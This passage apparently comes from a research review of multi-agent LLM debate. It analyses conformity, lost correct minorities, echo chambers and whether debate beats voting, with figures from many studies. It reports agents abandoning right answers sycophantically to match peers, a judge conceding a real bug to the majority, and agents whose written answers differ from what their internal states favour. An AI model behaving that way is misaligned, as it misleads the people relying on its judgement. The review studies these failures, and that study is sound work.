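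### Easier to mislead, or easier to correct?

Qu and colleagues concluded that peers mislead an agent more easily than they correct it. The standardised result seems to contradict this, mostly because it includes agents in a different position. Qu and colleagues' scripted peers all agreed with one another, so the agent had no supporter. The nearest match in Hao and colleagues' debates is the top row of the table, where the harmful rate is also higher, at 68.4% against 60.1%. That row has so few agents that the gap could be chance, but it does not contradict Qu and colleagues' conclusion. The difference is reversed in the standardised figures because 88% of their weight falls on agents with at least one supporter.

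The two designs also differ in how often wrong agents have right peers. A script can give every wrong agent six right peers, but in the live debates only 205 of the 1,811 wrong agents had a majority of right peers. Wrong agents with a right peer can therefore be easier to correct than right agents are to mislead, even if corrections are no more common over a whole debate.

The asymmetry that Qu and colleagues found also depends on their split-group baseline. It disappeared when Hu and Qu compared numbered peers with a bare request to double-check, and it was also absent with their other scripted peers. Six named peers, whose messages were much like those in the earlier experiment, raised the harmful rate by 56.5 points over the bare request and the beneficial rate by 55.8. A panel of supposed experts raised the two rates by more, 69.1 and 70.8 points respectively.

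Free-text answers seem at first to support the view that misleading a model is easier than correcting it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had the same four small models answer questions in one to three sentences, then answer again with or without six scripted peers. A separate language classifier estimated how strongly each final answer supported one particular wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, the average estimate was 14.2% with no peers. Six wrong peers raised it by 18.4 points to 32.6%, while six right peers lowered it by 5.2 points to 9.0%.

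But this measure could fall by at most 14.2 points and could rise by more than 85. It also tracks only one wrong answer, chosen at random, so it wouldn't fall if an agent corrected a different mistake. The same experiment also measured how close the final answer came in meaning to the right one, and by that measure right peers had more effect than wrong ones. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, right peers raised the average from 0.622 to 0.710, and wrong peers lowered it only to 0.602. This measure is biased too, because the right peers recited the benchmark's answer and a model could score well by repeating their words.

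The free-text results don't settle the direction either, because the live debates used GPT-4o, while the scripted-peer tests used much smaller models, often on easier questions. A direct test would run one model through both designs on the same questions. For a correct minority, the number of supporters mattered far more than the direction. In the live debates, a correct agent with three supporters was misled about a tenth as often as one with none.

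### Seven judges take a second look

A no-peer control can also show whether peers caused a whole group to agree. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct. The judges included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The true answer, which the judges never saw, came from running each program on a large set of tests. Each judge gave a verdict alone at round 0, and then the group debated for three rounds. In each debate round, a judge read the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, without knowing which model had written them.

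One round of debate removed most of the disagreement. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow to the end, the share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after the first exchange and to 99.3% after the third. The majority's accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%.

To find the cause, Shu repeated the first exchange from the same round 0 verdicts, but removed or replaced parts of it. One version asked each judge to look carefully at the program again, without showing it the peers' responses. Another showed the peers' real verdicts without their reasoning. A third replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones and gave stock phrases as reasons. The table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version.

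| What the judges had before them | Unanimous panels | Share of full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0, the program alone | 43.2% | |
| Random verdicts and stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| A request for a second look, no peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement therefore didn't depend on peers. It didn't depend on good arguments either, since random verdicts carry no information about a program, and judges who read them still largely came to agree. Every version also gave the judges a second look, so the shares overlap and can't be added together.

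Peers look more important when we count the panels that stayed divided. A second look alone left 46 of the 280 panels divided, compared with 29 when judges also saw their peers' real verdicts and 17 when they saw the reasoning too. Adding the reasoning raised unanimity by 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), though the longer prompt may account for part of that gain. So growing agreement in a debate is not evidence that anyone was persuaded, but the experiment doesn't rule out persuasion on the harder cases. It also gave arguments little chance to change verdicts, since the judges had to state their verdict on the first line of their reply, before any reasoning of their own.

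*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) looked inside Qwen3.5-9B for evidence that reading peers' responses differs from reconsidering alone. The researchers checked which option the agent already favoured before it wrote any reasoning. In debate, 65.4% of the changed answers were already settled at that point, compared with 22.3% when the agent reconsidered alone. Most of the changes in debate therefore can't have come from the reasoning the agent wrote afterwards, though they could have come from the peers' reasoning, which it had just read.

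### Did the judges follow the majority?

Shu also reports that 96.3% of the verdicts that changed in the first exchange moved towards the majority of the peers shown. This isn't strong evidence of conformity, because the majority was nearly always right, so a judge that corrected its own slip would usually move the same way. In the no-peer version, judges couldn't see which side the majority was on, yet most of their changes must also have gone towards it, or unanimity couldn't have risen so far.

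The random verdicts have a similar problem. Each one read "correct" with probability 0.82, to match the judges' usual rate, so six of them have a "correct" majority about 99% of the time when they aren't tied. Shu found that 89.5% of changes followed the displayed majority and takes this as a sign that judges follow whatever they see. With these verdicts, the figure shows little more than that most judges who changed went from "incorrect" to "correct", and most of the programs were in fact correct. Setting the probability at 50% would have tested Shu's explanation much better.

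Judges agreed less often after seeing random verdicts than after a second look with no peers, which is the better evidence that the labels had some effect. How often a judge changes its verdict seems to depend largely on the individual model. With real peers, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The seven models ranked in almost the same order with random peers.

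### A later check with no close votes to correct

Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, so any judge that dissented from a wrong majority was right. At round 0, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of these. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, all of them unanimously. At least 14 of the 16 correct minorities had disappeared. In one debate that Shu quotes, a judge found a real bug but gave way on the grounds that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". We can't tell from the unanimity figures for the controls how many of the 14 would have disappeared if the judges had taken a second look without debating, because those figures combine panels that were right with panels that were wrong.

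Once a correct minority has disappeared, a later check may be unable to correct the decision. Shu tested a check that ran each program on a fifth of its tests and substituted the result for one of the seven judges' votes. Replacing one vote can reverse a four-to-three decision but not a wider one. At round 0, ten of the 291 decisions were four to three. Shu replaced each judge in turn, and eight of the 2,037 replacements changed the decision, all from wrong to right. Those eight involved only two programs. After one round of debate, two four-to-three decisions remained, and no replacement changed the outcome. After two rounds, there were no four-to-three decisions left.

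This loss did not reduce accuracy. The debate corrected two wrong majorities and overturned no correct ones, so it did as well as the check would have. The more serious loss is disagreement as a warning that the majority may be wrong. Shu points out that two-thirds of the round 0 errors came with visible dissent, but so did about 60% of all verdicts. Majorities were wrong on 9% of the divided panels and 7% of the unanimous ones, so dissent alone was a weak warning. A close vote was a much better warning. Over all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the four-to-three votes and 85.5% of the rest.

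Shu observed very few of these close votes in debate because a program was dropped as soon as a script failed to find a verdict in even one judge's reply, which happened far more often on disputed programs. Of the 98 programs with a four-to-three vote at round 0, 86 had dropped out by the end of the first exchange. Most failures involved Doubao-Seed-1.6, and the other six judges moved towards unanimity just as quickly without it. In a smaller test on 141 competition maths problems, unanimity also rose, from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, while unanimous errors increased from one to seven. Neither test settles what debate does to the most disputed cases.

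A check that can overrule any verdict can act even when the vote isn't close, but it needs some way to tell which verdicts to doubt. When Shu let the partial tests overrule the judges only on close votes, the tests corrected the verdicts on two programs at round 0 and changed none after the debate. When the tests could overrule any verdict after the debate, they changed three, one for the better and two for the worse. Shu recommends running such a check on the round 0 votes, before the judges reconsider, because even a second look without peers removes most of the disagreement.

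## What repeated rounds do to disagreement and independence

Most disagreement disappears in the first exchange, as Shu found with seven judges, but most debates go on for two or three rounds and some for ten or more. Another round can help agents find mistakes, but it can also lead the remaining correct agents to abandon their answers.

People call a debate an echo chamber when agents repeat one another's views until they all agree. The measurable sign is that agreement rises from round to round while accuracy doesn't. Estornell and Liu's theorems predict this pattern for groups that share a misconception. Researchers have to follow the same group through every round to observe it.

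### Losing the vote, then the answer

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied teams of ten copies of the same small model. By round 3, consensus among Qwen2.5-7B agents had reached 90.1%, while the team's accuracy was 60.7%. Ministral-3-8B did worse on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The table compares its debates with a self-correction condition in which agents could not see their peers' answers. Both conditions start from the same answers, labeled round 1.

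| Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy, debate | 27.7% | 18.3% | 20.7% |
| At least one agent right, debate | 57.0% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| At least one agent right, self-correction | 57.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

Before the first exchange, 57% of the questions had at least one correct agent, but the team answered fewer than half of those correctly. The team's accuracy fell nine points after the first exchange, even though slightly more questions now had at least one correct agent. After the second exchange, some groups had no correct agent left. A correct minority can therefore be outvoted a round before its last member abandons the right answer.

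The second row is useful because agents converging on the right answer can't lower it. It falls only when more groups lose their last correct agent than gain their first. Some of the rise under self-correction may be luck, since ten agents that keep changing their answers separately have more chances to hit the right one. But on 100 questions that self-correction got right and debate got wrong, 96 of the debates began with at least one correct agent and 56 with a correct majority.

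### Twelve rounds with three agents

*Who Convinced Whom?* followed groups for longer. In its main experiment, three copies of a model debated 2,400 questions for three rounds. The questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, such as whether to refuse a request. A longer experiment ran for twelve rounds on 600 of these questions. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. A self-reflection control ran for the same number of rounds.

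After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at round 0 were unanimous, depending on the model. Under self-reflection, about 36% were. Debate also settled answers sooner. In 70% of Llama's debates, no agent changed its answer after round 1, compared with 14% of its self-reflection runs. Qwen's figures were 90% and 80%. Between rounds 6 and 11, the debating agents wrote about eight million tokens with almost no effect on their answers.

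To trace what moved an agent, the researchers measured how strongly it favoured a disagreeing peer's answer Y over its own previous answer X:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

They then changed one part of the prompt and recorded the shift in m. For Qwen, a peer's answer without reasoning raised m by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 1.8. The reasoning without the answer raised m by 1.31, which multiplies those odds by about 3.7. Describing the peer as having a good track record shifted m more in all three models than describing it as a professor did.

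Swapping the labels on two replies, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own latest opinion, raised m by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. Moving the same text to another place in the prompt changed m by at most 0.03. Agents evidently give extra weight to whatever the prompt presents as their own opinion, an effect that neither mathematical model of debate includes. This could explain why debates settle so quickly, since once an agent adopts a peer's wrong answer, the next prompt presents that answer as the agent's own.

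### How many independent voters remain

A vote can correct mistakes only if the agents don't all make the same ones. Score each of n agents 1 on a question if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' scores. If one score has variance σ², the average of all n has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

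m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three agents count as three voters when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

On questions that had divided the agents at round 0, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, depending on the model. Agents that reflected alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. If three agents are equivalent to m independent voters, the correlation between them is ρ = (3/m − 1)/2, which gives about 0.90 to 0.97 for debate and 0.21 to 0.38 for self-reflection. Much of the loss of independence came early, since the debating agents were already equivalent to only 1.15 to 1.33 voters after three rounds.

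The self-reflection values make separate agents look more independent than they usually are, because they come only from questions that divided the agents. Leaving out the questions that all three agents got right or wrong together lowers the correlation between them. On all questions with a reference answer, three agents that reflected alone for three rounds were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters, and debating agents to 1.07. The twelve-round values also come from only about 45 groups.

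### Correction would also produce agreement

Agents should agree after a successful debate. The effective number of voters therefore falls when one agent finds a mistake and convinces the others, just as it does when they all copy an error. Three agents that end up unanimous on each of 100 questions count as one voter whether they are right on 95 of them or on 55. A value near one means that the final vote adds almost nothing to a single agent's answer, but the agents may already have pooled what they knew during the debate.

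Accuracy partly indicates which happened. For Qwen and Gemma in *Who Convinced Whom?*, the majority answer after three rounds was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the round 0 vote. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could be chance. These gains are small, but there were also few disputes to settle. Even after twelve rounds without communication, Qwen agents were unanimous on 83.6% of the 600 questions.

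Any process that makes agents agree will turn some two-to-one errors into unanimous ones, so a rise in unanimous errors can overstate the harm debate does. On questions that had divided the Qwen agents, 40.0% of groups agreed on a wrong answer after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 20.9% under self-reflection. But unanimity of any kind was also higher under debate, at 98.9% compared with 36.8%. If questions with a reference answer became unanimous at the same rate as the rest, agreement on the right answer was about 59% under debate and 16% under self-reflection, a larger difference than the one for wrong answers.

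Among Qwen groups that began split two to one and became unanimous within three rounds, the initial majority's answer won 76% of the time, both in groups that ended right and in groups that ended wrong. How often correct minorities won depends on how many of these groups ended right. If one of the two initial answers was always right and half the groups ended right, lone agents overturned 24% of wrong majorities and 24% of right ones, so being right gave them no advantage. If 60% ended right instead, they overturned 32% of wrong majorities and 17% of right ones.

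Comparing debate with self-reflection gives clearer evidence of harm. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen groups ended unanimous on that answer 76% of the time in debate and 54% in self-reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%. Debate therefore removed the remaining opposition to many wrong majorities, although in some of these groups no member had started with the right answer.

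An agent can also agree in its reply without being convinced. *Silent Dissent* (2026) compares the answers agents write with the answers their internal states favour. When three copies of Qwen3.6-27B debated factual questions, the accuracy of their written answers fell to 30% in round 2 and rose to 44% in round 3. The answers read from their internal states stayed between 66% and 69% accurate. If the agents had been persuaded, both measures should have fallen. Across models, however, the internal answers weren't reliably more accurate than the written ones.

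### Peacemakers and troublemakers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a disagreement fails to produce the right answer. Its "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of questions that don't end with every agent right, among those on which the agents disagree at round 0 and at least one is right. Groups that still disagree at the end therefore count as collapsed too.

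The table shows their results after five rounds without a judge, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For mixed groups, the accuracy given for a model answering alone is that of the better model.

| Group | MMLU-Pro, alone → debate | Collapse rate | CommonsenseQA, alone → debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5% → 66.6% | 62.7% | 85.5% → 83.6% | 81.7% |
| 2 Llama | 62.9% → 62.0% | 62.1% | 85.0% → 83.7% | 86.4% |
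| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5% → 65.8% | 55.3% | 85.5% → 81.0% | 80.4% |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5% → 72.1% | 31.7% | 85.5% → 85.6% | 43.4% |
| 3 Llama | 62.9% → 65.2% | 36.6% | 85.0% → 84.5% | 49.4% |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5% → 73.0% | 27.5% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 43.3% |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5% → 70.4% | 33.3% | 85.5% → 84.9% | 51.6% |

Groups of three had much lower collapse rates than pairs and were usually more accurate. The two measures are linked partly by definition, because a disagreement that ends with everyone right lowers the collapse rate and raises accuracy. But when a judge chose the final answer for two Qwen models and a Llama model on CommonsenseQA, the collapse rate rose from 43.3% to 59.1% and accuracy also rose slightly.

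Yao and colleagues attribute collapse to sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini score how far each agent echoed its peers instead of reasoning for itself, and across the CommonsenseQA debates this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. This doesn't establish that sycophancy was the cause, because the two measures overlap. The scoring instructions count changing an answer to match peers without independent reasoning as sycophancy, so a single switch from a right answer to a wrong one can raise both. The sycophancy scores also rose in later rounds, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

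They then varied how readily the agents gave way, using eight system prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", told to put accuracy before agreement, to a "peacemaker", told to please the other agents. Two Qwen peacemakers had the lowest accuracy of any Qwen pair on CommonsenseQA, 82.0%. The best Qwen pair reached 83.9%, barely above the 83.6% without these prompts. When Qwen was paired with Llama, two troublemakers did best, scoring 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without the prompts.

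Yao and colleagues nevertheless recommend mixing the two types, partly because a peacemaker with two troublemakers did best in a three-agent test. The evidence for mixing is weak because they tried 45 combinations for each pair of identical models and 81 for the mixed pair, and the best of so many would probably beat the baseline slightly even if the prompts had no effect.

### Degeneration of thought

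Early work on debate addressed a different failure, in which a single model becomes confident in an answer and then can't produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even when the answer is wrong. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He et al., 2023) introduced the term "degeneration of thought" for this. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls around another with three times its radius. It answered 3, reflected, and answered 3 again, while a debate reached the right answer, 4. On 200 questions with similarly misleading intuitive answers, self-reflection scored 27.5% and debate 37.0%.

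In degeneration of thought, a model working alone keeps its first mistake, whereas a model that converges with other agents can replace its right answer with a peer's wrong one. The same model may be prone to both. Liang and colleagues guarded against easy agreement by instructing one debater to oppose the other and having a judge choose the answer. The higher disagreement they measured in debate therefore comes partly from the prompt.

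Models don't always keep their answers when they reflect alone, either. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, 86% of Llama's self-reflection groups included at least one agent that changed its answer after the first round. Sampling settings may explain some of the difference from Liang and colleagues' results, since they set the temperature to zero and the later experiment used 1.0.

### The first exchange and the later ones

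Groups that start with a correct majority most often lose it in round 1. Li and colleagues found that 18.6% of the losses first appeared in round 2 and 22.5% in round 3, which leaves about 59% for round 1. Some groups with a wrong majority after round 1 later recovered. The smaller share of losses in later rounds doesn't show that those rounds are safer, because fewer groups are still in dispute by then. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, changes from right to wrong answers still outnumbered corrections in round 2.

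The gains from debate also come early. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents turned written planning problems into equations, and one round of debate raised accuracy on a set of complex problems from 54.1% to 79.3%. Later rounds usually added little.

Results on longer debates are mixed. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that many studies report only three or four rounds. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 agents discuss questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning, for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds but jumped at round 10, so the trend is weak. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found little benefit from extra rounds and a slight decline on maths problems. Increasing the group from two agents to six, however, raised accuracy on those problems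 from 53.4% to 56.6%.

Which agents see which answers may also matter. In *PEAR* (2026), the accuracy of groups with one central agent peaked at round 2 and declined at round 3, on both Qwen-2.5-14B and GPT-5.4-nano. The paper attributes the decline to a mistaken central agent spreading its error, which later rounds reinforce.

In other experiments, accuracy rose over several rounds. In *The Value of Variance* (2026), five agents on a mixture of models gained two to three points for every five extra rounds. In a pilot with 50 hard science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimity and accuracy rose together until about round 4 and then levelled off, as one would expect if agents were correcting one another. Both experiments combined different models, which may have more distinct mistakes to correct than copies of a single model do.

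Past discussion can also make agents less willing to reopen a question. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a group's final answer and asked whether they wanted to change it. On StrategyQA, agents challenged the answer 60% less often when they could also read the discussion that produced it. But the challenges they made rarely improved the answer.

Keeping answers varied isn't enough to make debate much more accurate. In one variant, agents first wrote separate drafts, then saw only one another's previous solutions. Their final answers were less alike in wording and meaning, and accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 7.4%. Telling agents to be more critical made their answers just as varied but raised accuracy by only 1.1%.

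### Stopping early

A debate can stop once all the agents agree. Laddha and colleagues point out that this preserves answers that every agent gets right at the start, because there are no later rounds in which agents could abandon them. Stopping early also preserves mistakes that all the agents share. When *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applied the rule, debates stopped after fewer than two rounds on average, and the agreed answers were right in 67.9% to 94.9% of cases, depending on the subject.

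Continuing a debate after the agents agree rarely helps. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had agents judge whether documents were relevant to a search, and continued 651 debates that had reached agreement in round 1. In round 2, 96% of the groups still agreed, and that level held through round 5. The rate of spurious agreement was lowest in round 2, at 3.9%, and rose to 5.1% by round 5.

Ending a debate only when all agents agree can't protect a correct minority, because the debate continues as long as the minority disagrees. Another option is to stop when discussion no longer seems useful. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes debates in which agents remain deadlocked or merely swap answers, and reports that four rounds worked best. Liang and colleagues let a judge end the debate whenever it judged an answer correct. On translation, this worked better than any fixed number of rounds, and forcing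 every debate past the first round lowered quality.

If a debate stops while the correct agents are still outnumbered, a majority vote will produce the wrong answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) therefore trains a model both to decide when to stop the debate and to choose the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B agents, this method scored 67.2% on MMLU, compared with 62.4% when the model only decided when to stop and a majority vote determined the answer. On GSM8K, the scores were 83.8% and 79.4%.

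## Debate compared with a plain vote

A debate takes more computation than a vote, because the agents read one another's replies and answer again. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the final vote is right more often than a vote among the same agents at round 0.

### Repaired and broken questions

Debate repairs a question when the round 0 vote is wrong and the final vote is right, and it breaks a question when the reverse happens. On every other question the two votes are both right or both wrong, so

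debate accuracy − vote accuracy = R − B,

where R is the share of all questions that debate repairs and B is the share that it breaks. In Li and colleagues' debates among open models, for example, 804 repairs and 251 breaks in 6,525 debates make up the gain of 8.5 points.

A correct minority has already lost the round 0 vote, so R and B don't change if it switches to a wrong answer. Debate can do worse than voting only by breaking questions where the correct answer led the vote, with either a majority or a plurality (the largest share of a divided vote).

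For example, suppose five agents answer four questions, and the agents that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer.

| Question | Right agents at round 0 | Right agents after debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Right both times |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Right both times |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Right, then wrong |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Wrong both times |

The agents' average accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, but the vote's accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Debate adds four right answers on questions 1 and 2, where the majority was already right, and loses one on question 3, which makes the majority there wrong. Here R is 0 and B is 1/4.

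Losing the correct minority on question 4 doesn't affect the vote, but it ends the group's chance of correcting its answer. Before the debate, for every question, at least one agent had the right answer, so a checker that could recognise right answers would have scored 100%. After the debate, it could score at most 75%.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared a vote on five agents' round 0 answers with nine versions of debate. Agents read all the others' replies, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent that combined them. The study tested each arrangement with two, three and five rounds. The table gives percentages for the debate version with the best average for each model. Both versions had two rounds, with the Qwen2.5-7B agents reading all the others' replies and the Llama-3.1-8B agents reading only some.

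| Task | Qwen alone | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama alone | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetics | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional Medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Formal Logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
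| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting has a higher average than debate for both models, even though the comparison favours debate by using the best of nine debates. With Llama, voting also scores higher on six of the seven tasks.

With Qwen, the vote's average lead of 3.1 points over debate comes entirely from two calculation tasks, Arithmetics and GSM8K. On the other five tasks, debate wins four and ties one, with an average lead of 1.3 points, though some of these wins are tiny, such as two questions out of 126 on Formal Logic. The two calculation tasks are also the tasks where the limit on reply length, or the script that looks for the final answer, may have lowered debate's score. The martingale theorem, by which an agent's chance of being right stays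 constant on average, might explain a near tie, but not debate's loss of 23 points on simple sums.

More discussion didn't help. When Qwen agents read all their peers' responses, their average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. With a central agent, the Llama group fell to 56.7% after five rounds, below a single agent's 62.0%.

Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-32B on two tasks. The vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, while both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. A single 32B agent scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, surprisingly far below the 87.1% of the smaller Qwen model from the same series. The script may have missed many of the 32B agent's answers, so comparing voting with debate is probably more reliable than comparing either with a single agent.

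They also gave Qwen2.5-7B agents different professions to play. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and 89.0% in its best debate. On Professional Medicine, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% by debating. Debate can therefore beat a vote at round 0, but its wins in these experiments were small and some of its losses were large.

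### Spending the same effort on more votes

A vote at round 0 uses fewer answers than a debate. Three agents that answer three times each produce nine answers, so a fairer test compares their debate with a vote over nine separate answers. Researchers call such a vote self-consistency when all the answers come from one model.

Doubts about debate on these grounds go back at least to 2024. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) describes two early examples. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) found that debate can do worse than a single model using self-consistency. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2024) found that a single agent given enough information can match or beat a debate.

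In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the matched test on 23 open models, the largest with 109 billion parameters. Averaged over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a single agent scored 80.4%, a debate among three copies of the model 84.4%, and a vote over nine answers 84.8%. The vote and debate clearly differed only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the votes, and nearly all the extra tokens came from agents reading one another's replies.

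Agents may still have gained from their peers despite this tie. In a separate test with ten teams of mixed models, a vote on the independent answers scored 84.6%, and a vote after one exchange scored 87.2%. Across the debates, agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and dropped a right one in 4.0%. But collecting more independent answers, with no exchange, raised accuracy about as much.

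Much of the apparent conflict between studies of debate comes from their choice of baseline. Li and colleagues measured gains from debate over a vote by the same three agents, and *Who Convinced Whom?* measured smaller gains over the same kind of vote. These gains show that debate corrected more wrong answers than it introduced, but not that it was a good use of the extra computation.

Teams of mixed models overturned 63.7% of wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Ferreira and colleagues still found that debate among three different models scored 88.4%, while a vote over nine answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Across 80 teams and four tasks, debate scored higher in 83 of 320 comparisons. For teams of five agents from four models, debate and a vote over 15 answers were about equal. Debate was clearly better in one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU, when the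 team's weakest model supplied two of the five agents. With five types of team and four tasks, one such result could easily be chance.

These experiments also revealed a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the transcript grows with each round. In some debates the transcript left no room for a reply, so agents returned empty answers, which the script marked wrong. In three tests with seven Qwen3.5-27B agents, at least 93% of the final replies were empty. Debate initially trailed the matched vote by 1.84 points. After Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with more room, the difference was 0.06 points. The same fault may have affected the results of any study that doesn't report how many replies were empty or cut short.

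Debate and voting can also be equally accurate even when debate changes many answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. When R and B are both large but nearly equal, a method that could predict which questions debate would repair would be much more useful than debating every question.

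### Debate compared with reconsidering alone

The extra computation could instead let each agent reconsider its answer without seeing the other agents' answers. Hao and colleagues compared both debate and this independent reconsideration with a plain vote by five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Only questions on which the agents disagreed went to a second round, so neither method could correct a mistake that all five agents shared.

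| What the agents did | Vote accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answered once | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidered alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Saw peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Saw peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

When the agents reconsidered alone, their vote changed from wrong to right on 130 questions and from right to wrong on 75, a net gain of 55 questions, or 1.1 percentage points. Full debate produced the same number of correct votes. It was right on 107 questions that the agents got wrong after reconsidering alone, and wrong on 107 that they got right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so any real advantage for either method is likely to be small.

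As in the four-question example, debate gave individual agents more correct answers but didn't increase the number of correct group votes overall. Some of the extra correct answers were probably in groups that already had a correct majority, and others in groups where the correct agents were still too few to win the vote.

Full debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone. This figure understates the extra tokens needed to read peers' reasoning, because both totals include the 3,500 tokens used in round 0. After round 0, debate used about 3.6 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone.

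Each method got 107 questions right that the other got wrong, which suggests that running both could be useful. A checker that always picked the right vote when the two differed would reach about 79.5% accuracy, roughly two points above either method. Without such a checker, running both would take more compute, and the group would have to guess which vote to trust.

*The Cost of Consensus* makes a similar comparison for teams of ten agents, with a vote after the third round. The table also shows how often at least one debating agent had the right answer at the end, which is the highest score a perfect checker could get. MMLU-Hard is a set of difficult MMLU questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

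| Task and model | Debate | Reconsidering alone | At least one debater right | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 48.7% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 74.3% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
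| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 81.0% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 69.3% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower in all six rows and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, only debate was right in 3.4% of cases and only reconsidering was right in 5.6%, which gives the 2.2-point difference.

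The largest loss, 27.6 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard, is doubtful because the agents could write at most 350 tokens per reply. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit had made 82.2% of Ministral's answers unreadable, because its replies grew longer after it received the other agents' replies. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for MMLU-Hard but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard, so many of the right answers that Ministral seemed to lose there may have been cut off.

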